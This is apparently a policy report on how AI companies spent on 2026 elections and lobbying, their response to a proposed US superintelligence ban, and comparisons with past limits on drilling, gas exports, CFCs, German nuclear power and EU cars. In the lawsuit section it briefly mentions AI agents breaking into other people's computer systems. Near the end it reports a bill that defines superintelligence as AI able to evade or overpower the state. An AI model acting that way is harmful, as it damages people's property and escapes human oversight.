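Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given much more to Public First Action, a non-profit connected to the network. Its two donations, the second in late July, total $40 million, according to the *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

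Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the non-profit has other donors, because it can use Anthropic's money for policy work and the other donations for campaigns. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate.

Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Anthropic's employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

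Meta has put its election money into state races, allocating $65 million to committees that support AI-friendly candidates in 2026, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. States have written most of the AI rules that American companies must follow, so this spending makes sense for a company worried about those rules, but it would do little to stop a federal ban.

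### Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member, was seeking the Democratic nomination for the state's 12th congressional district. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The total, about $23 million, is higher than Sledge's $21.3 million, possibly because the two counts include different affiliated groups or use filings from different dates. Earle counts $10 million from groups linked to Anthropic. By any of these counts, the network that wanted more regulation outspent the one that wanted less.

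Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a candidate who had helped write an AI law but didn't replace him with an opponent of such laws. It may still have shown other legislators that they could face similar opposition if they wrote one. Sledge traces this method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed what the industry wanted.

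Most of the money in the race, the industry's most expensive, was on the side of regulation. This contradicts a common complaint about the industry, made by Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The November elections

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. A week before election day, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI products they had not asked for.

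Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day.

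Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First, and Democrats won control of Congress. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is too strong, because a Republican in a close race could have lost for many reasons other than AI.

Still, the money bought less than its donors had hoped. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the industries' super PACs won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was plainly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, which suggests that it could not find enough useful places to spend its money.

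### Why the published totals differ

Reports on AI election money give totals from about $50 million to $265 million, mostly because they count different things. For example, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* counts pledges.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
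| $50.7 million | Spending by both AI networks on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, including primaries | Stan, citing White's tracker |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |
| More than $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits | Campaign Legal Center |
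| At least $265 million | Pledges by technology companies to super PACs | *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* |

The best figure for what AI groups spent on the congressional elections is $79 million. Cryptocurrency groups account for $170 million of the two industries' combined $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Meta's $65 million for state races should be added to the $79 million only if Meta spent all of it, which is not certain.

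The gap between $79 million and the $180 million that donors gave exists partly because Leading the Future kept about $20 million and Anthropic's $40 million came with limits on its use. The remaining $40 million or so could have paid for staff, research, policy advertising, and state races. The $265 million in pledges covers technology companies in general, so it probably includes money from outside the AI industry.

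Cryptocurrency groups spent about twice as much as AI groups, although the companies backing them are worth far less than Nvidia or Anthropic. How much the companies have at stake therefore explains little of the difference in spending between the two industries.

### State laws and pre-emption

Much of the industry's campaign has aimed at state laws. Congress can pre-empt these, either by passing a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws or by barring states from legislating on a subject. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) describes an aggressive industry push for Congress to pre-empt state rules on matters such as deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance.

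The pattern began in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and accept some liability for disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on transparency.

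In 2025 the industry lobbied for a clause that House Republicans put in President Trump's tax bill to prevent states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz treated the freeze as a top priority, while most companies let trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce lobby for it. A Microsoft vice president warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

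Officials in all 50 states objected to the freeze, including some Republican attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect a state law against unauthorised AI imitations of musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

The freeze was also a temporary limit, though it would have bound legislatures instead of companies. Its ten-year term did little to win over opponents. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said a decade "might be a little long", but Blackburn and Josh Hawley wanted the whole provision removed because they objected to what it would stop states from doing. An end date may also do little to persuade a company that objects to what a pause would stop it from doing.

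The campaign continued after the defeat. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order's effect depends on what judges decide, although Issue One calls it a moratorium on AI regulation. Leading the Future then spent most of its 2026 election money on candidates who might vote for pre-emption in Congress.

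### Heavy spending against mild rules

The RAISE Act does not stop anyone from training or selling a model, and complying with it would cost a large developer a tiny fraction of its revenue. Yet Leading the Future spent more on defeating one of the law's authors than Anthropic spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The industry will evidently start an expensive campaign even when no ban, permanent or temporary, is threatened.

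This weakens the idea that a pause would escape serious opposition because it is temporary. A two-year pause would cost developers far more than safety plans and incident reports do. If the industry spends tens of millions of dollars fighting mild rules, it would probably spend at least as much fighting a pause that had a good chance of passing.

The evidence is less useful for comparing a pause with a permanent ban. Most state AI laws have no end date, so opponents of the RAISE Act were fighting a mild but permanent rule. Spending against a severe but temporary limit would be a better test, but nobody has yet spent heavily against one.

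Donors may also have been concerned about more than the RAISE Act. Some could have expected disclosure rules to lead to licensing, and licensing to a halt. For them, the $8.1 million would have been partly meant to prevent stricter laws, including the kind that Sanders and Casar later proposed. Others may have cared mainly about the cost of following different rules in 50 states. It is unclear from the donation records how many donors held each view.

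Leading the Future's retreat after June also suggests that its spending would not rise in proportion to the threat from legislation. Its donors had plenty of money left, but open support from the AI industry had become a liability for candidates. A serious bill to ban superintelligence might therefore lead to more private lobbying, trade association work and advertising about China or jobs, but not much more spending in the AI industry's own name.

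### The response to the Sanders–Casar bill

There are few public signs of an industry campaign against the bill. The best evidence that companies object to it is Casar's mention of resistance in the tech industry to a pause without an international agreement. That pause is the temporary part of the bill, and Roll Call quotes no company on the permanent ban.

Two of the employees who endorsed the bill explained why. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. We can't infer from a few employees' views what their companies would do if the bill came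 to a vote.

The known lobbying about slowing down has been for permission to do so, through a request for an antitrust exemption that Law360 reported. A company could want that exemption and still oppose the bill, because the exemption would let developers set the terms of a slowdown themselves.

Companies also seem to have organised little response to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It was an appeal with no bill or penalties attached, so lobbyists had nothing to amend or defeat.

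### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had asked Sanders and Casar for "a more measured approach" seven weeks earlier.

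The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computer systems that AI agents have broken into. They also say they have had to divert staff and money from other work, presumably to show that the companies have harmed them and that they can therefore sue.

When the lawsuit was filed, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This early silence means very little, because companies often let their lawyers read a complaint before answering it. The complaint also quotes Musk and Amodei on the dangers of AI, so a company that called the fears absurd would contradict its own chief executive or a rival's.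 Any money spent fighting the case will go to trial lawyers and will not appear in lobbying reports or super PAC filings.

OpenAI has said more about a similar request from Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT users. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The company replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had better safeguards. It also said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

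That reply is consistent with a company that objects more to falling behind its rivals than to stopping. It could also be a convenient argument to make in court while no industry-wide rule is close to passing. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking for an order against developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that it shares human values. Such an order would be a conditional ban on one company, and OpenAI did not comment on it.

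### Why has there been so little opposition to a ban?

The most obvious explanation is that the Sanders–Casar bill has had almost no chance of passing, so companies don't need to spend money opposing it. Trump opposes much milder oversight, and he could veto the bill even if the new Democratic majority passed it.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill a week before the third quarter ended, so lobbying reports for that quarter could have captured very little of any response. A company could also have lobbied against the bill and listed the subject only as "artificial intelligence". The campaign for pre-emption and friendlier legislators would also make a ban less likely, even without mentioning one.

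Companies may also have decided that a public fight would hurt them. After the defeats in November, an advertisement defending the right to build superintelligence could easily increase support for the bill.

Finally, many companies may not much mind a narrow ban. Most of them sell or supply AI that falls well short of superintelligence, and some of their executives fear losing control of superintelligence. But if this were the main reason for their silence, they should have objected loudly to the bill's pause, which would affect their next models immediately. Apart from the complaints that Casar mentioned, they have been almost as quiet about the pause. Their silence so far is therefore better evidence that they don't expect the bill to pass than that they would accept a ban.

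The next lobbying reports, due on 20 January 2027, will be the first to cover a full quarter since Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. A committee hearing in the new Congress would be more informative, because companies would have to decide whether to oppose the ban, the pause or both.

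## How did other industries respond to permanent and temporary limits?

Congress has not come close to passing a ban or a pause on frontier AI, so nobody knows how hard AI companies would fight either one. But governments have imposed both kinds of limit on other industries. In 2010 the United States stopped deepwater oil drilling for several months, and in 2024 it stopped approving most new gas exports while officials reviewed their effects. Permanent limits include the phase-out of CFCs (chemicals that damaged the ozone layer), Germany's exit from nuclear power, and the European Union's rule against new petrol and diesel cars from 2035.

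### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month suspension on drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies could keep pumping oil from the 591 deepwater wells already in production, much as AI developers could keep selling existing models during most kinds of pause.

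Hornbeck Offshore Services sued ten days later. About 40 other companies joined the case, according to Southwick's (2013) appeals court opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. They owned supply vessels and shipyards or provided other services to drillers, according to the 2010 ruling in the same case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

Suppliers had more reason to hurry than oil producers. At the 12% return used earlier, a producer that sells the same oil six months later at the same price loses about 5.5% of the oil's value. A company that hires out boats loses the whole fee for every idle day. Chipmakers would be in a similar position if customers stopped expanding their data centres.

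The industry was divided. In mid-May, when the government had stopped issuing new drilling permits throughout the Gulf, drilling contractors asked for an exemption for shallower water, according to Petroleum News' *IADC seeks shallow Gulf drilling reprieve* (2010). A coalition of shallow-water companies also gave the government a presentation on why it considered shallow-water rigs safer. The government later cited this presentation to explain why it had set the limit at 500 feet, so part of the industry had helped to justify stopping another part. Hornbeck was on both sides, since Drilling Contractor's *IADC collaborating with members, government to get all rigs back to work* lists it as a member of the shallow-water coalition.

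On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium, calling it "blanket, generic, indeed punitive". He found that the government had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all 33, or considered suspending rigs individually until they met new safety rules. Five of the seven engineers who had reviewed the government's safety report said they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. Feldman accepted that a better-reasoned suspension might have justified the harm to companies. A court could similarly block a federal department's order to halt AI training if the department did not explain why the halt had to be so broad. The ruling is less relevant to a halt that Congress wrote into law, because Congress does not have to justify its laws in the same way.

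The companies won in court, but drilling did not restart. Shell kept paying for an idle rig while it waited for the government's appeal, according to Energia.gr. Salazar told senators the day after the ruling that he would issue a new moratorium. The new version, issued on 12 July, had the same scope and substance as the original but a fuller explanation. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. The government had stopped most new deepwater drilling for about four and a half months, despite the initial court ruling against it.

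Estimates of the moratorium's cost varied with who made them. Federal agencies calculated in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months and that the Gulf Coast would temporarily lose up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The economist Joseph Mason estimated a loss of more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion of economic activity, as Van Ryan reported in *New Study* (2010) for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby. The industry-aligned Institute for Energy Research had published an earlier version of his work, *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). The government was defending its own policy, but its preliminary estimate of 23,000 lost jobs was higher than Mason's.

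The agencies lowered that estimate mainly because drilling companies had kept most of their workers and nearly all the rigs had stayed in the Gulf. This suggests companies expected the halt to end. Keeping workers probably reduced the damage too, since a driller that still has its crew can restart quickly. Small businesses were less able to wait, and the agencies expected them to suffer most of the job losses.

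Mason also estimated that a permanent ban on offshore drilling in the Gulf would, in the worst case, lead to a loss of more than 400,000 jobs and $95 billion, according to a magazine article that the House Natural Resources Committee (2010) circulated. Those figures are about 20 times his estimates for the six-month halt, though they cover the whole country and possibly more kinds of drilling. Dozens of companies still went to court over the six-month halt within two weeks, even though the estimated losses were much smaller. The US Chamber of Commerce (2010) supported them with a brief to the appeals court.

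The Interior Department issued new safety rules on 30 September and made compliance a condition for drilling permits. *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, by the national commission on the oil spill, records that some companies called these rules a "de facto moratorium" even after the halt ended. AI developers might object in the same way to the charters that would follow the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

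### The gas export pause

In January 2024 President Biden's administration stopped issuing new licences to export liquefied natural gas to countries without a free trade agreement with the United States, so that the Department of Energy could review how growing exports affected the climate and the economy. The pause had no fixed end date. It postponed decisions on new projects, but terminals that already had licences could keep exporting gas.

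State governments led the opposition in court. Sixteen Republican-led states sued over the pause, and on 1 July a federal judge in Louisiana, James Cain, sided with them, according to Fortune's *Biden administration can't pause consideration of natural gas export projects* (2024). Cain wrote that the pause appeared to be "completely without reason or logic". Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal court judge bans Biden administration LNG export pause, immediate impact unclear* (2024) called the ruling a victory for both the states and industry groups.

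The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Federal Court Halt Ban on LNG Exports* explains that the government sought to have the case dismissed, arguing in part that the pause was not a final decision on any application. Judge Cain ruled against the pause anyway. A long delay can harm a company waiting to build as much as a refusal, especially if its customers sign contracts with suppliers elsewhere.

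Opponents of the LNG pause sometimes cited figures much larger than the losses it could cause. Louisiana's attorney general said that $61 billion of planned infrastructure in her state was in danger, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks Biden Bid to Halt New LNG Exports Over Climate*. That was the full value of the projects, but a pause costs only the value lost to delay or cancellation. For example, if the projects would eventually be worth $12 billion more than they cost to build, a one-year delay would reduce their value by about $1.3 billion at a 12% return. The Association of Corporate Counsel also mentions 18,000 Louisiana jobs in producing and exporting the gas, but many of those jobs depended on terminals that could continue to operate.

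The ruling had less immediate effect than its supporters hoped. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Federal Judge sides with Louisiana and strikes down Joe Biden's illegal assault* announced that the export ban had ended at once, but ABC News' *Judge sides with 16 states, putting on pause Biden's delay* reported that projects were unlikely to move quickly. A court can order officials to consider an application without requiring them to approve it. The industry got what it wanted mostly through the election of President Trump, who ended the pause when he returned to office in January 2025.

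### CFCs and DuPont's change of position

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, spent most of the next decade opposing strict limits. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont went further and announced that it would stop making CFCs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

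Scientific evidence best explains the timing. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont made its announcement nine days later. But science does not fully explain the company's longer-term behaviour, because DuPont had known about the theory for 14 years and about the Antarctic ozone hole for nearly three. One question in INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, is why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

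Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. Once the company accepted that CFCs were destroying ozone, people with skin cancer could have accused it of knowingly selling a dangerous product. But they would have struggled to link their illness to one company's chemicals, and ending production would not have undone past sales. DuPont also continued to make CFCs in both rich and poor countries while it introduced substitutes between 1988 and 1995, according to Smith (1998). If liability had been its main concern, it would probably have stopped sooner.

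Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasise profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising alternatives, but these cost more to make, so few customers would have bought them while cheap CFCs remained on sale. International limits could create a market for the alternatives.

A ban can be profitable for the company that makes the banned product. In a hypothetical case, a producer sells 100 units of an old chemical for $1 each and makes 5 cents of profit on each, or $5 in total. After a ban, customers need only half as much of the substitute because they use it more carefully, but they pay $4 a unit, of which $1 is profit. The producer's total profit rises to $50 even though it sells less. This explains why DuPont might have wanted all producers to stop selling CFCs at once but still have refused to stop alone.

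One weakness of the profit explanation is that DuPont had introduced substitutes for only some uses when it made its announcement. It warned that if the rest were not ready in time, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes. Its managers were taking a commercial risk, although they could control some of it by influencing the schedule.

Maxwell and Briscoe also name the threat of regulation at home as one of the causes of DuPont's strategy. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most European countries had not. If stricter American rules were coming anyway, an international agreement would at least restrict DuPont's foreign competitors. European producers, including Britain's ICI, resisted strong limits for longer. DuPont's interest in restricting its competitors resembles the AI companies' preference for rules that bind their rivals.

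Together, the new evidence and the threat of regulation best explain why DuPont stopped resisting in 1988. Profit from substitutes better explains why it supported a complete phase-out instead of merely obeying one. The evidence that liability influenced DuPont is weaker. It also helped that CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could have survived even if the substitutes had failed.

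DuPont supported a phase-out of CFCs but objected to a faster schedule. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects business warnings that it considers exaggerated. Developed countries ended most CFC production by the start of 1996 without such disruption. DuPont's warning may have been sincere, because in 1990 it could not be sure how quickly substitutes for CFCs would become available.

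Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies' control of technology gave them political power. Regulators needed producers to develop substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and had to rely on them for much of the information about when the substitutes would be ready. Falkner accepts that rules sometimes forced companies to innovate, but thinks this account leaves out the companies' influence.

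Environmental groups welcomed DuPont's change but continued to criticise the company. In *Du Pont*, Greenpeace objected that the company's promise to stop selling CFCs covered only the United States and other developed countries. The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries to use CFCs until 2010, which gave producers extra years of sales. Critics also objected to some substitutes because they still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

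### Germany's exit from nuclear power

German utilities accepted a slow exit from nuclear power but later fought a faster one. Under an agreement with the government that became law in 2002, each reactor could generate a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. The companies would not build new reactors but could earn money from the existing ones for many years. A more sympathetic government extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

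The Fukushima disaster in Japan reversed this within months. In March 2011 Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The utility RWE sued over the order within weeks. In August a new law closed eight units permanently and required the rest to close by the end of 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* describes. The permanent closures came before the companies could get a final ruling on the three-month shutdown.

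The utilities then spent almost ten years in court. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court found that parts of the 2011 law violated the owners' property rights. The government offered compensation in 2018, but the Swedish utility Vattenfall challenged the terms. In 2020 the court ruled that Germany must completely rework its compensation system, according to DW's *Vattenfall wins case against German nuclear phaseout* (2020). The judges did not change the nuclear phaseout or its timetable, according to Clean Energy Wire.

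In 2021 the German government agreed to pay companies about €2.428 billion for the nuclear phaseout, according to its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Nuclear Engineering International lists the amount for each company.

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Vattenfall received 59% of the money, largely because it had fewer ways to avoid the loss. Other utilities kept some reactors until 2022 and could use them to generate the electricity that their closed reactors had been entitled to produce, but Vattenfall argued that it could not. The smaller payments to EnBW and E.ON covered investments they had made when the government extended reactor lives in 2010, according to Greentech Media. These companies lost money because they had believed the earlier exit would not happen.

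In return, the companies withdrew their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case against Germany. S&P Global reported that Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called the agreement "acceptable to us" and welcomed an end to costly disputes. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of an energy crisis.

Germany's temporary tax on nuclear fuel cost the utilities almost €6.3 billion from 2011 to 2016. The Constitutional Court struck down the tax in 2017, and Energia.gr reported that RWE's shares rose by 6.34%. The tax refunds were worth more than two and a half times the later settlement for closing the reactors. A company can therefore have good reason to fight a temporary measure for years. These figures do not show that the tax did more damage than the permanent exit, because the settlement did not cover every loss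 from the closures.

### Europe's rule on petrol and diesel cars

In 2023 the European Union decided that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide. In practice this would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids. Drivers could keep the cars they already owned, and carmakers would have 12 years to change what they made.

The long notice also gave opponents 12 years to change the rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the required cut in emissions from 100% to 90% of the 2021 level. Its stated purpose was to give manufacturers "additional flexibilities", according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling* (2025). *European Commission set to severely weaken 2035 combustion engine ban* (Dahl and Fortuna, 2025) described the proposal as a huge win for the car industry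 after months of lobbying.

The ten-point change to a 90% cut would allow average emissions of 11 grammes per kilometre, and the Commission estimated that 27% to 29% of new cars could still have a combustion engine, electrive (2025) reported. If 28% of cars produced all of those emissions, they would emit an average of about 39 grammes per kilometre. An ordinary petrol car emits far more, so most of these cars would have to be plug-in hybrids or electric cars with a small engine to recharge the battery.

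In November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for an even lower target of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could also earn credits for using low-carbon European steel, which would bring the cut to 95% on paper. Leroy notes in *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2* (2026) that the committee's position was more generous to carmakers than a compromise France and Germany had reached three weeks earlier.

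The 100% target is still law. *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* (Durán, 2026) reports that the full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026. Parliament would then have to agree a final text with the member states. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) calls the committee's vote a U-turn and attributes it to pressure from national governments as well as the car industry.

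Carmakers were divided. Volvo Cars and Polestar, which had invested heavily in electric models, urged the EU to keep its 2035 target, while companies that still earned most of their money from combustion engines wanted more time. Both groups could sell electric cars after 2035 but did not expect to do equally well. Chinese manufacturers were already selling cheaper electric cars, and a European company that had spent a century improving engines would lose much of its advantage. The Commission's industry chief, Stéphane Séjourné, presented the proposal to weaken the rule as a "lifeline" for the industry, according to eNCA's *EU weakens 2035 combustion-engine ban to boost car industry*, while environmental groups called it self-sabotage.

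### What the cases have in common

| Limit | Planned length | Value at risk | What companies could still sell | Did the industry split? | What opponents or companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf drilling | Six months | $1.8 billion of drilling spending, by the government's estimate | Oil from existing wells; shallow-water drilling | Yes, over shallow water | Service companies sued after ten days | Government halted drilling for about four and a half months |
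| US gas exports | Until a review ended | The cost of delaying new projects, including $61 billion of them in Louisiana | Gas from licensed terminals | No major split among exporters | Sixteen states sued | Judge blocked the pause; Trump later ended it |
| CFCs | Permanent, after a phase-out | About 2% of DuPont's sales | More expensive substitutes | Yes, DuPont moved before European producers | DuPont opposed limits, then supported a phase-out | Developed countries ended most production by 1996 |
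| German nuclear power | Permanent, with some closures at once | At least the €2.4 billion later paid | Electricity from other plants | Little over the exit, but losses differed | Utilities sued, mainly for compensation | Reactors closed and owners received compensation |
| Petrol and diesel cars in the EU | Permanent, after 12 years' notice | Most of carmakers' current sales | Electric cars | Yes, over whether to keep the target | Many carmakers lobbied to weaken it | Target still in law, but probably about to fall |

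The drilling moratorium provoked immediate and fierce opposition even though it was temporary, and DuPont changed its position to support a permanent limit. Businesses therefore don't always fight bans harder than pauses.

How soon a limit took effect explains these industries' responses better than whether it was permanent. The drilling moratorium started almost at once and led to a lawsuit within ten days. German utilities agreed to a slow nuclear exit but sued over a fast one. DuPont supported ending CFC production but objected to an earlier end date. The German and DuPont cases are especially useful because the companies and products stayed the same while the schedule changed. An AI pause that started immediately might therefore face opposition sooner than a ban on a kind of AI that nobody expected to build for ten years.

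The length of a limit also affected what companies wanted from a court. Hornbeck needed drilling to restart within months, because a ruling after the moratorium ended would not have brought back the lost business. Owners of closed German reactors could wait ten years for a payment. A permanent ban might therefore lead to a longer and more expensive legal fight, but no rush for an emergency order. Its opponents would also have more time to weaken it, as European carmakers have done.

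A company seems more likely to support a lasting limit if the permitted product gives it an advantage over its rivals. DuPont expected its substitutes to be more profitable than CFCs and had the technology to compete. Having electric cars to sell was not enough to win the support of many European carmakers, which feared that these cars would bring lower profits and stronger competition from China.

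Germany's three-month shutdown of its oldest reactors became permanent, which also gives investors and developers some reason to doubt that a pause will stay temporary. The other two pauses did end. Salazar lifted the drilling moratorium early, and the gas pause lasted about a year. Three cases are far too few to estimate the odds.

### Limits of the comparison

We selected these five cases, and a different selection could point the other way. DuPont's change is famous partly because companies rarely ask for a ban on their own products. The stakes also differed, since CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while some service companies in the Gulf depended heavily on deepwater drilling. We can't tell how those service companies would have responded to a proposed permanent ban on the same drilling.

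The legal form of each limit may explain some of the difference in speed. Both American pauses came from executive decisions, which companies and states could quickly challenge for lack of explanation. Governments created the three lasting limits through treaties or legislation, which took longer to write and gave companies more chances to negotiate. If Congress passed a pause and a federal department ordered a ban, the ban, rather than the pause, might reach court within days.

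In all five cases, the limit affected products that companies already sold or projects they already knew how to build. Because nobody sells superintelligence, a narrow ban on it would take away an expected future business, and companies might have fewer workers to lay off and fewer idle assets to cite in court. But investors may expect superintelligence to earn far more than any existing product, which was not true of CFCs or German reactors.

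The substitute for superintelligence would be less capable AI, which could not do everything that developers promise superintelligence would do. By contrast, a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and a German customer could hardly notice which power plant supplied the electricity. Developers also already sell less capable AI, so they wouldn't have DuPont's opportunity to replace a cheap product with a more profitable one. They could gain only by selling it for longer and to more people.

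DuPont had more reason to accept a ban than American AI developers would have under a national law, because the Montreal Protocol eventually covered its main foreign rivals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If the United States alone banned superintelligence, American developers would be closer to the position of Europe's carmakers, because Chinese competitors would be free to develop the product that might replace theirs.

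## Could a permanent ban be written so that companies resist it less?

DuPont accepted the end of CFCs partly because it had substitutes to sell, and Germany's utilities dropped their lawsuits once the government agreed to pay them. Legislators who want a permanent ban on superintelligence could try to lower resistance in similar ways. They could narrow the ban, compensate companies for their losses, choose when it starts, or make repeal so unlikely that companies stop waiting for it.

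### ControlAI's proposal

ControlAI, a non-profit, campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes a ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that developers would get around a data centre ban by improving their algorithms, using existing sites or building abroad. They add that the United States would give up computing power that has military and economic uses while China kept building. They propose that each country ban superintelligence immediately, even if no other country does. Countries would act only jointly to restrict its "precursors", such as chips and today's models, under agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

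A narrow ban should reduce opposition from chipmakers and neoclouds, which lose the most when construction stops, and from developers that want to keep selling their existing products. In the earlier example, a narrow ban cost the company 2.8 instead of 15. In the model of lobbying as a contest, companies with a stake that small would spend 77% less against the ban.

However, the law that ControlAI drafted for the United Kingdom covers much more than its slogan suggests. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it but may consider narrower measures.

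ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. No AI on sale today appears able to do that. But the bill would also criminalize work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills". These are the abilities to break into computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, obtain large sums of money, and develop weapons or other dangerous technology, all with little human direction.

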